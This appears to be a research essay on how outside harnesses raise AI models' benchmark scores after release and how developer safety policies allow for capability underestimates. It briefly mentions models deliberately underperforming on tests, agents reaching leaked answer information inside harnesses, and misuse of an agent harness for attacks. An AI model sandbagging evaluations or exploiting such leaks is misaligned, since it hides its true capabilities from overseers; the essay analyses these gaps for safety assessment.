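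### GPT-6 Astra: two scores on the same hidden games

ARC Prize ran that test itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports results on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The standard harness let the model choose which notes to carry forward. The other, called a provider adapter, kept the model's hidden reasoning and used compaction, the two features OpenAI had recommended in July.

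At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness for $26,098, and 98.6% with the adapter for $17,332. At high effort, it scored 54.8% and 99.9%, and the run with the adapter cost less than half as much. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best result in the standard harness. ARC Prize normally runs each test only once, so the small differences between the adapter scores may be due to chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of about 36 points or more between the two setups at every setting.

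The adapter contained no advice about the games, and its makers couldn't have tuned it to games they had never seen. After OpenAI's July post, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objected to harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports, so the increase isn't a post-release gain. But it shows how much an evaluator could have missed by using only the standard harness. Any customer could have used the same features immediately.

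TNW also criticised a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% for mixing the two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. The newer model therefore added about 55 points, and the adapter added another 36 at the same effort.

### Two earlier cases from late 2025

Poetiq, a small AI company, had earlier raised a model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and the model scored about 31% on its own. Two days later, Poetiq announced a much higher score for a system that had the model repeatedly check and revise its answers. By 9 December, ARC Prize had verified that Poetiq's system scored 54% on the hidden semi-private puzzles, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Google's high-effort version of the model,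 Gemini 3 Deep Think, had scored 45%.

Poetiq's system cost $30.57 per puzzle, less than Deep Think's $77.16 but much more than ordinary models. ARC Prize's 2025 results list Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. Part of Poetiq's gain therefore came from using more compute at runtime, not only from a better method.

Poetiq's first announced figures covered only public puzzles, and The Decoder warned that models' lower scores on hidden puzzles suggested they had memorised some of the public ones. The verified result is stronger evidence, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk that the semi-private puzzles have leaked through companies' services.

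Poetiq later reported 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and said it had made no adjustments for that model. This suggests that the harness worked with more than one model, but not that it would work on other kinds of task. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* quotes an observer who objected that the approach was specific to ARC and might not help with real problems.

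The second case is closer to what people use models for. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and the benchmark's organisers reported that it scored 42% in their own harness, CORE-Agent. Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) recounts that about a week later Nicholas Carlini told them the model did far better in a harness based on Claude Code. Carlini was not part of the benchmark team, but he works at Anthropic.

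The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* lists the new score as 77.8% (35 of 45 tasks), at a cost of $87. The organisers then checked the answers by hand, found marking errors and raised the score to 95%. They declared the test solved on the benchmark's page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

About 36 points of the rise from 42% to 95% came from the new harness. The other 17 or so came from better marking, which changed the measurement rather than what the model could do. The 36-point figure could be slightly off if the marking errors affected one harness more than the other. The newer model also mattered, since the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42.2% in Claude Code. The older model cost nearly four times as much to run.

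### How soon the gains came

The table uses scores from the same set of tasks in each row and leaves out the corrections to CORE-Bench's marking.

| Model and release date | Test | First score | Later score | Time after release | Cost of the later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles | 31% | 54% | Verified within 3 weeks | $31 per puzzle |
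| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CORE-Bench Hard | 42% | 78% | About 2 weeks | $87 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 41% | 100% | 5 days | $2,986 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | 63% | 99% | Same day | $17,332 |

These delays are far shorter than the years that console programmers needed, partly because the builders had finished most of the work before the model came out. Lehmann and colleagues had compared four versions of Tycho with Opus 4.8 by 13 July, so when Anthropic released Opus 5 eleven days later, they only had to run the best version with the new model. Claude Code also existed before Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's customers could use compaction before Astra.

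In these cases, most of the elicitation gap came from setups that already existed when the first testers ran the model. An evaluator could have found much of it by trying the leading public harnesses. The costs in the table cover running the model but not the builders' time, which nobody reported.

Short delays also make it less likely that an unannounced update to the weights explains the gains. The update would have had to come within days of release, and it would not explain why Astra got two very different scores at launch.

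There is little evidence about gains that take longer than a few months, because builders move on to newer models. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated their study later in 2026, they used four newer models instead of Opus 5. One of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 100% on the public games for about $31, compared with $2,986 for Opus 5 less than four months earlier. This 96-fold drop in price came from a new model and a revised harness, so it doesn't show how much cheaper Opus 5 itself became to use. The test also can't measure any further gain once a model has scored 100%.

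### Built-in answers, repeated runs and missing failures

A harness can also raise a score by containing the answers. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of human players, with no contribution from the model. Another of the foundation's demonstrations, listed as the "Human Intelligence Harness", scored 95.3%.

The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, and then tried the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three public ones, so the harness did carry over to one new game, although the foundation took the results as evidence that such harnesses don't carry over.

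Agents that can run code may also find information that their builders didn't intend to give them. Rodionov checked for this, found leaks in earlier versions of his harness, and closed them. Similar leaks could affect other results from builders who didn't check.

Repeated runs can also inflate a score if builders keep only the best one. Lehmann and colleagues found that two rival teams had rerun only the games that went badly. The team behind the PRO-LONG harness raised its score from 94.6% to 97.4% this way. Schema used the stronger model Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, so its 99.0% isn't the score of any single model. An attacker who can start again may also keep the best of several attempts, but that result has to be compared with a first score that was also the best of the same number of attempts.

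People are more likely to publish a success than a failure, which is the biggest problem with the record. The community leaderboard has some weak results, and Lehmann and colleagues identified the models behind them. The table compares harnesses on the public games.

| Harness | Model | Score | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a-evolve | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.3% | $5,300 |
| TELL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.9% | $1,406 |
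| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | $1,040 |
| Tycho | Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | $6,510 |

With the same model, TELL scored more than three times as high as a-evolve for about a quarter of the cost. OpenClaw, which the foundation adapted and ran itself, barely helped Opus 4.7. The model scored 5.2% with it, which was still more than the 0.18% that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had reported for the semi-private games.

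The reported costs are less reliable than the scores. OPINE-World's builders reported $1,040, but Lehmann and colleagues calculated from the released records that the same run would cost $12,400 to $15,200 at list prices. Lehmann and colleagues had an interest in the result because they were comparing OPINE-World with their own system, but a more than tenfold difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

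The leaderboard has 13 entries for ARC-AGI-3, not counting the foundation's "Human Intelligence Harness". Four scored above 80%, all using GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and four scored below 25%. NOOA's builders got 50.2% when they ran their harness with GPT-5.5 and 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits the view of Goemans and colleagues that complex harnesses can help more as models improve.

These counts don't show how often outsiders get a large gain, because nobody knows how many builders tried and gave up. One of the few well-publicised null results is METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which found no reliable benefit from two popular harnesses, as METR had also found in earlier tests with other models. METR's own harnesses already kept a record of what the agent had done, whereas the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded much of it, so the ARC results had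 far more room for improvement.

### Finding real software flaws

Results in games and scientific code are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. Finding security flaws is more direct evidence, and the best-known early example is Google's Big Sleep, the agent with a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it found a flaw in widely used software, and the developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release.

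Big Sleep's model and harness together found a real flaw, so neither benchmark tuning nor grading errors can explain the result. But Google didn't report how well the same model did on the same code without the harness, so we can't tell how much the harness added. Big Sleep also came from a model developer rather than an outside builder.

Goemans and colleagues cite several outside teams that have since built systems to find software flaws. They also describe a case of actual misuse, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code in autumn 2025. This case is evidence that some attackers will put serious work into a harness. Once someone has worked out how to build an effective harness, others can copy it freely, even if the model's weights remain secret.

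It is less clear whether the gains on ARC-AGI-3 would carry over to such work. A model that forgets its reasoning after every action would probably do badly at a long attack as well as a long game. But harnesses for cybersecurity tests usually keep the conversation, so evaluators who use them have already fixed the fault that lowered the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra so much. Biology may differ even more, because a novice in a laboratory doesn't get the immediate feedback a game gives.

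### Contests and revised safety findings

A contest could give better evidence if many teams tried to get the best performance from one fixed model and the organisers published every result. ARC Prize's competitions come closest. The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. In 2026, ARC Prize added a $37,500 award for the best open-source ARC-AGI-3 systems submitted by 30 June. The winner, Tufa Labs, had a small open-weight model play by writing and running short programs, much as the Duke harness did.

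These contests use hidden tasks, which limits how closely teams can tune their systems to the test, and the results include weak entries as well as strong ones. But teams can choose different models and train them further. The 2025 winners trained a model with 4 billion weights on artificial puzzles, and it continued training during the test. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of a better harness on a fixed set of weights.

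There appears to be no public case of a developer raising a safety finding because outsiders later got more from the same model. The nearest example is a single score in OpenAI's launch post for Astra, which included older models for comparison. TNW reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browsers, changed from 5.5% to 11.5% after publication. The new figure came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell, and the company said it was considering changing it back. AISI also got higher results from the same models on its cybersecurity tasks when it raised their token limits, but it did so in its own tests, not in response to outsiders' work.

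The lack of revised findings doesn't mean the original ones were right. An outsider who wants to check a biology or hacking result usually has to work with a model that refuses such requests and often can't get the developer's test questions. A developer that has already put a model in its highest risk category has little reason to test it again.

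## Estimates and forecasts of how large later gains will be

A developer can't tell from past cases of large gains how much more people will later get its next model to do. To estimate that, some researchers have put past improvements on a common scale and extended the trend. Others have forecast test scores separately for simple and elaborate harnesses. Enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts, and the one for simple harnesses was much too low.

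### Turning a better score into training compute

Ten more points on a maths test may be a bigger or smaller advance than ten more on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, dealt with this by asking how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with compute C gets a higher score with a new technique, and an ordinary model would need training compute C′ to reach that score. Then

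compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Davidson and colleagues worked from scores in published papers and ran no experiments. One paper covered OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which included a model with 6.7 billion weights and another with 175 billion. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, the small model did better with solved examples in its prompt than the large one did without them. Both were trained on 300 billion tokens, and training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the large model took about 26 times as much compute to train (175 / 6.7). Adding examples therefore helped the small model on this test at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. On two other tests, the small model with examples beat a model only about twice its size, so the gain was equivalent to about twice the training compute.

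Where there was no larger model to compare with directly, the researchers fitted a line to estimate how much extra training compute would produce the same gain. In one maths experiment, about 200 times more training compute raised the score from 52% to 72%, and a better way of training the program that picked the answers added 8 points. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, those 8 points equal the gain from using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute.

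A line relating models' scores to their training compute becomes unreliable when it is used to convert a gain larger than the score difference between those models. LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action and learns from failures, scored 71 on the HotpotQA test, while the simpler ReAct loop scored 32. GPT-4 had outscored GPT-3.5 by 15 points with an estimated ten times the training compute. At that rate, the 39-point gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. Davidson and colleagues called this figure very uncertain because it rests on only two models.

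### Large gains at low cost

Most of the techniques studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The table shows the techniques that do not change the model's weights.

| Technique | Estimated gain | Runtime cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times |
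| Chain of thought (having the model reason step by step) | About 9 on several tests, but 1.2 to 2 in a second estimate | 10 times |
| The LATS agent | More than 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| A thousand times as many attempts | More than 100 on contest programming | 1,000 times |

The other techniques, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, involve further training and so produce a different model. This training usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at about $50 million, so 1% would be about $500,000 and 0.01% about $5,000. Many people who couldn't train such a model could therefore afford to improve one.

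The two figures for chain of thought differ because they compare different models. The first used Google's PaLM family, whose largest model was trained on too little data for its size. That model was therefore weaker than its training compute suggested, and a smaller model with chain of thought could easily match it. The second used Anthropic models without this problem. It gave gains of 1.2 to 2 on seven tests and a meaningless 0.05 on an eighth, where the larger model happened to do worse than the smaller one.

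That eighth result points to a general flaw in the measure. Because the measure compares a technique with extra training, it can become enormous or absurd on any test where extra training does little. It is undefined if a model can't do the task without the technique, because then no C′ exists. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many harnesses for this reason, although harnesses make up much of what people build around a model after release.

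The same factor can also mean different numbers of points on different tests. A fivefold gain corresponds to about 6 points on the maths test above and 10 on HotpotQA. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, summarised the work as showing that these techniques improve capabilities about as much as five times more pre-training would. That summary is broader than the evidence supports, since each figure applies to particular tests, and a technique's inventors may have chosen those tests because the technique did well on them.

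### Why the gains don't multiply

If one technique gives a 5-fold gain and another a 4-fold gain, the two together give a 20-fold gain only if the second helps as much after the first as it did alone. Often the two techniques correct some of the same mistakes. Suppose a model fails 100 tasks, and each technique fixes 40 of them. If 30 tasks are in both sets, the two techniques together fix 50, not 80. Davidson and colleagues expected this kind of overlap but had too little data to measure it.

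In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how gains from changes to model training combine. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but a small model trained with all the changes gained only a factor of 7.9. They also found that some gains depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about an eighth of the compute of an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Gains from harnesses may combine differently, but these results give reason to distrust any total that comes from multiplying separate gains or applying a small model's gain to a large one.

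### What reasoning models changed

Davidson and colleagues' figures are for an earlier generation of models. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length without being asked, which builds a form of chain of thought into the weights.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates the size of this gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. It compared reasoning models with their likely predecessors on science and maths tests. OpenAI's o1 gained a factor of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across the models and tests, the factors ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10.

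Only part of this is a gain from a fixed model. Users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can turn on longer thinking without changing the weights, so Epoch could separate the effect of longer thinking from the effect of training. The two contributed about equally, so a factor of 10 would be the product of roughly a factor of 3 from each. The longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Epoch had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from, so both figures are rough.

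### The SaferAI forecast

In March 2024, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* extended the work of Davidson and colleagues into a trend. Lifland, Becker and Campos wrote the paper for SaferAI, an organisation that wanted to estimate how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as techniques improved.

They started with the gain from each technique and adjusted it, largely by judgement, to estimate the gain on an "average task". When a new technique overlapped with earlier ones, they raised its gain to a power below 1 before multiplying it by the earlier gains. For example, they put earlier tools at a factor of 9 and Toolformer, a method for teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, at 7. Because the tools did similar things, they used a power of 0.3, which gave a total of 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16, instead of 63.

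They then combined five groups: tools, prompts, harnesses, ways of choosing between answers, and training data. With the group totals sorted from the largest, C₀, to the smallest, C₄, their formula was

total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

The formula raises each group's total to a power and multiplies the results. The first power is 1, and each later power is 0.6 times the one before. The group totals for late 2023 were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, so the formula gives a gain of about 45,000 times. Multiplying the totals directly would give about 860 million.

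By this method, the total gain had grown about tenfold a year. The 0.6 was a guess, and values from 0.3 to 0.8 gave growth of 4 to 40 times a year. One of the few results relevant to the guess came from combining ReAct and LATS on HotpotQA. Using the same two-model line as before, Lifland and colleagues estimated gains of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,850 for both, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. So techniques sometimes combine fully, though the figures are too uncertain to show how often.

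Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. It also doesn't describe a fixed model, because it includes fine-tuning that costs up to 10% as much as the original training and combines results from different models. People were spending more on runtime compute over the same period, so the trend overstates the gains possible on a constant budget. Any techniques that the survey missed would make the trend understate the gains.

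The growth also can't continue forever for one model. Lifland and colleagues thought it practically impossible to make GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. If so, its total gain on the task would be less than 10,000.

Taken literally, the forecast means that by March 2026 people could have improved GPT-4 as much as a hundredfold increase in its training compute would have. No published study appears to have tested this. METR's experiment with GPT-4 covered only methods from early 2024, and its estimate that a better harness added 8 points was uncertain.

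### Forecasts for simple and elaborate harnesses

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues forecast test scores directly, which makes their work easier to check. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then used an S-shaped curve to predict the model's test score from that rating. When they tried this method on older models, its typical error was about 10 percentage points.

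They made two forecasts. The "low-elicitation" forecast used 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. The "high-elicitation" forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public harness.

Better harness design does not explain all of this 29-point gap. The leading harnesses usually used more runtime compute, and many contained instructions written for this test. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so part of the gap could come from different weights.

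The table compares the forecasts with what happened. The results for simple harnesses come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which ran every model with only a command line. The best score for early 2026 comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

| Event on SWE-bench Verified | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a simple harness, January 2026 | 54% | About 76% |
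| Best score, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% in February |
| Best score reaches 90% | March 2026 | Between late February and 1 September 2026 |
| Simple harness reaches 90% | January 2028 | By 1 September 2026 |

The high forecast was fairly good, but the low one missed by 22 points and more than a year. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models could make their forecasts too low, and this seems to have happened. They expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate harnesses in January 2026. The actual gap was about 5 points, because the models had become much better at working with simple tools.

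Flaws in the benchmark make the later scores hard to interpret. OpenAI checked 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found that about 82 had faulty tests or descriptions that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass. That is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model with no prior knowledge of the tasks or their fixes might be expected to score no higher than about 84%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97% when Vals AI ran the benchmark. OpenAI had also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the official fixes or task descriptions from memory, so the highest scores may partly reflect recall.

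For Cybench, the set of hacking tasks, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores of 55% with low elicitation and 66% with high elicitation for January 2026. They thought the gap was smaller than for programming because far fewer people had tried to build good harnesses for Cybench. A small gap between public results may mean only that few people have looked for a better method. This matters for dangerous capabilities because most public work on harnesses concerns ordinary programming.

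### How far a search can get

A simple calculation shows how the gain might depend on the number of people searching for better harnesses. Suppose each harness design gives an AI model a score drawn at random from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows how far above average the best design is expected to score.

| Designs tried | Best score above the average, in points | Added by the last tenfold increase |
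|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 19.3 | 3.1 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of designs adds less than the last because designs get rarer at an increasing rate as their scores rise. One design in 10 is more than 6.4 points above the average, one in 100 more than 11.6, and one in 1,000 more than 15.5. In general, the expected best of n designs is at most 5 × √(2 ln n) points above the average, and this limit grows very slowly as n increases.

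In this model, the elicitation gap shrinks as testers try more designs. If testers try one design and outsiders later try 10,000, the outsiders can expect to score about 19 points higher. The difference falls to less than 12 points if the testers try ten designs, and to about 7 if they try 100.

A standard deviation of 5 is probably too high for general-purpose harnesses that work properly. When Yao and colleagues compared seven harnesses, the best beat the worst by 5 to 9.5 points for nine of their ten models. The highest and lowest of seven draws from a normal distribution are about 2.7 standard deviations apart on average, so the standard deviation in those results is roughly 2 to 3.5, and some of that variation is due to chance. If the standard deviation were 2.5 instead of 5, every gain in the table would be half as large.

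The model also assumes that people can tell which design is best. If each measured score has a random error of 5 points, the true score of the design that looks best out of 100 will on average be only about 9 points above the mean, rather than 12.5, because part of its measured lead is due to chance.

The result changes much more if builders share what they learn, as they do in practice, and start from the best known design instead of a random one. Suppose they run four rounds, trying ten variations in each and keeping the best. If every round added as much as the first, these 40 designs would bring a gain of 31 points, compared with 11 from 40 independent ones. Later rounds would probably add less, but Davidson and colleagues give several examples of techniques that built on earlier ones.

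Trying many designs helps less when the designs are similar. If the scores of any two designs have a correlation of 0.75, the best design's expected advantage over the average is half what it would be if the designs were independent, and the best of 10,000 such designs is expected to score lower than the best of 25 independent ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a study in which AI models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, found that some techniques appeared in almost all the designs. Counting public harnesses therefore overstates how many different ideas people have tried.

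The same study found that the weaker model gained more from harnesses written by stronger models than from those it wrote for itself. An old model's performance could therefore keep improving as newer models design harnesses for it. However, the best harnesses worked partly by turning regularities in the test into fixed rules, which may not carry over to other tasks.

A new kind of tool or memory can produce a gain that would be almost impossible under the bell curve. Keeping GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between moves raised its score on ARC-AGI-3 by about 36 points. If the standard harness were average and the standard deviation were 5 points, fewer than one design in a trillion would do that well. Gains like this come from changing what the model can see or do, and nobody can use the spread of existing designs' scores to estimate how often they will occur. The search model is therefore useful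 for estimating gains from refining known methods, but it is little help in estimating the largest gains.

### Is the room for improvement growing?

Researchers disagree about whether outsiders will find more or less untapped capability in each new generation of models. Those who expect more point out that developers replace their models before anyone has explored them fully. Aaron Scher argues that the last models people fully elicited were probably the BERT family, small language models from around 2018 that thousands of researchers studied for years. Reasoning models reached the public only in late 2024, and Scher suspects that many more methods like reasoning remain to be found. He concludes that no one can confidently set an upper limit on how useful today's models could become, even if all training stopped.

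Searching for better harnesses has also become cheaper where a computer can check the answers. In Vals AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 88.8% of SWE-bench Verified at about one cent per task. At that price, testing one harness on all 500 tasks would cost about $5, and testing 1,000 harnesses would cost about $5,000. Testing one harness with Claude Opus 5 would cost about $645. Davidson and colleagues add that larger models often gain more from the same technique, and that small models sometimes can't use it at all.

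The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, now brings out most of the capability that is easy to elicit. During training, models learn to plan, use tools and check their work, so a harness adds less. This would explain why Pimpale and colleagues' gap nearly disappeared, and why METR found no reliable benefit from popular harnesses.

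*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, found a similar pattern on a harder programming test. It compares OpenAI's Codex harness with one that offers only a command line. Codex led by 25 points with GPT-5, but by only 4 with the newer GPT-5.4. Scores were still near 50%, so the gap didn't shrink just because the model was running out of tasks to solve. But Codex led by 12 points with GPT-5.4 mini and by 15 with the even smaller GPT-5.4 nano, so the gap may depend more on a model's strength than on when it was trained.

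Vals AI found that models scored higher in a plain harness, which gave them only a command line, than in their developers' own harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in the plain harness and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the plain harness and 76.4% in Codex. The plain runs cost two to three times as much and took about four times as long, so some of their advantage probably came from extra runtime compute.

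Training may not be able to teach a model to do everything a harness does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports experiments in which "student" models were trained to reproduce the results of "teachers" working in harnesses. Students of the same size as their teachers never matched them. Larger students, longer reasoning and simpler harnesses narrowed or closed the gap. The study also proves, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, that a harness running a search procedure can solve problems that a model limited to short reasoning cannot.

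Reinforcement learning captures some of the gains that could otherwise be made after training, but it also makes new ones possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about half of its gain from longer thinking, which users can extend by paying for more tokens. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models. Training is extracting more from models, but faster progress also gives builders less time to work with each one.

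For common programming tasks, the evidence suggests that the room for later gains is shrinking, at least when comparing working harnesses. The evidence is much weaker for other tasks. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch found that reasoning models had barely improved at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken. Developers also have little reason to train a model to carry out a biological attack, so they may leave more of its ability in that area for others to draw out. The 36-point gain by GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models then available, was on unfamiliar games.

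In a fair test, the same team would spend the same amount of time improving a harness for each new generation of models, using new tasks on which the models start with similar scores. Without such a test, a shrinking gap in programming is a poor reason to expect a small gap in biology or cybersecurity.

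## What developers' policies and the law now require

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all accepted in writing that a test can miss part of what a model can do. None of their current policies specifies how large an allowance to make for this. Anthropic's first policy included a figure, but the company removed that figure after about a year.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy, and traces these policies to a proposal METR made in 2023. Companies adopt them voluntarily. OpenAI's latest published *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. Google DeepMind published its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, and Anthropic's current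 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since July. The version before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had much more detailed rules on elicitation.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with a binding law.

| Document | Effort in testing | Whose resources | Safety margin | What prompts a new test after release |
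|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Highest settings, best available harness, almost no refusals | The attacker in the threat scenario | Uncertainty "incorporated", no margin defined | Major changes in features or access |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | "Appropriate" harness and runtime compute | People likely to build on the model in each scenario | An alert level below the capability threshold | A much more capable version |
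| Anthropic, 2025 (replaced) | Enough to stand in for a realistic attacker | A moderately resourced group | "Headroom" for the following months | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of better methods |
| Anthropic, 2026 | "Significant effort" | Depends on the threshold | None defined | No fixed trigger, but a new risk report every three to six months |
| EU Code, 2025 | State of the art | The people likely to misuse the model | Required | Signs that the earlier assessment no longer holds |

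No document in the table gives the margin a number.

### Whose effort the test has to match

OpenAI sets the most specific standard of the three current company policies. Its testers should approximate everything that the attacker in its threat scenario could get out of the model, using a version that hardly ever refuses and the best harnesses available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model. This testing should reveal much of the extra capability that existing setups can bring out. Testers can't try a harness that nobody has written yet, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

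AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that a test can provide one. If they are right, the upper bound has to come from an allowance added to the score. OpenAI mentions such an allowance only for a model that deliberately does badly on a test. If testers can't overcome this, they may use a "conservative upper bound" instead of the measured result. OpenAI gives no similar instruction for the more ordinary case of a poor harness.

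Google DeepMind is less specific about effort but looks further ahead. Its testers try to assess the systems that people "will likely" produce with the model, not just the model as released. The company concedes that other people may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a model's abilities, and concludes that its evaluations have to be conservative. Shah and colleagues, who work at the same company, had already acknowledged in 2025 that testers have no natural place to stop.

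Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does itself, so it may judge a model partly by how much its own work has sped up. The exception is reasonable because an AI company has a strong incentive to get the most out of its models for AI research, but not to build the best possible hacking agent.

Anthropic now describes the users it has in mind mainly in its thresholds. One threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another concerns a team developing a new type, with millions of dollars and members who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. The team could have access to a far better harness than people in the first group, so a single test score can't be used for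 both.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, testers had to imitate realistic attackers by removing safety training that might hide an ability and considering what an attacker could gain from harnesses, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They could leave out methods that needed confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The current policy has no equivalent instructions. Anthropic explains that AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

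### The buffer that Anthropic dropped

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic asked testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to keep a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. Anthropic measures such buffers in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

This is nearly the same unit as compute-equivalent gain, so the sixfold buffer can be compared with Davidson and colleagues' estimates. Most of the techniques they studied would each have used up most of the buffer, and some would have far exceeded it. At the SaferAI forecast's rate of ten times a year, the buffer would have lasted about nine months. Those estimates are rough and include fine-tuning, but they suggest that the buffer was modest.

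For a model still in training, the buffer also had to cover the rise in effective compute between tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy set the testing interval at a fourfold rise, so a model that began with a sixfold buffer could have only a factor of 1.5 left just before the next test. A released model with fixed weights gets no further training, so the whole buffer would be available to cover better elicitation.

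Anthropic removed both numbers in October 2024. It said that specific methods can become outdated and that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needs. The evidence supports the second reason. Davidson and colleagues' two estimates for chain of thought, for example, differed by a factor of more than four. Anthropic now decides case by case how close to the threshold is too close, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether it has been consistent.

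The 2025 policy kept a buffer but described it in words. Testers had to leave a margin in case someone stole the model or changed it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service in the following months. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with better elicitation before the next full round of tests. Anthropic admitted that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

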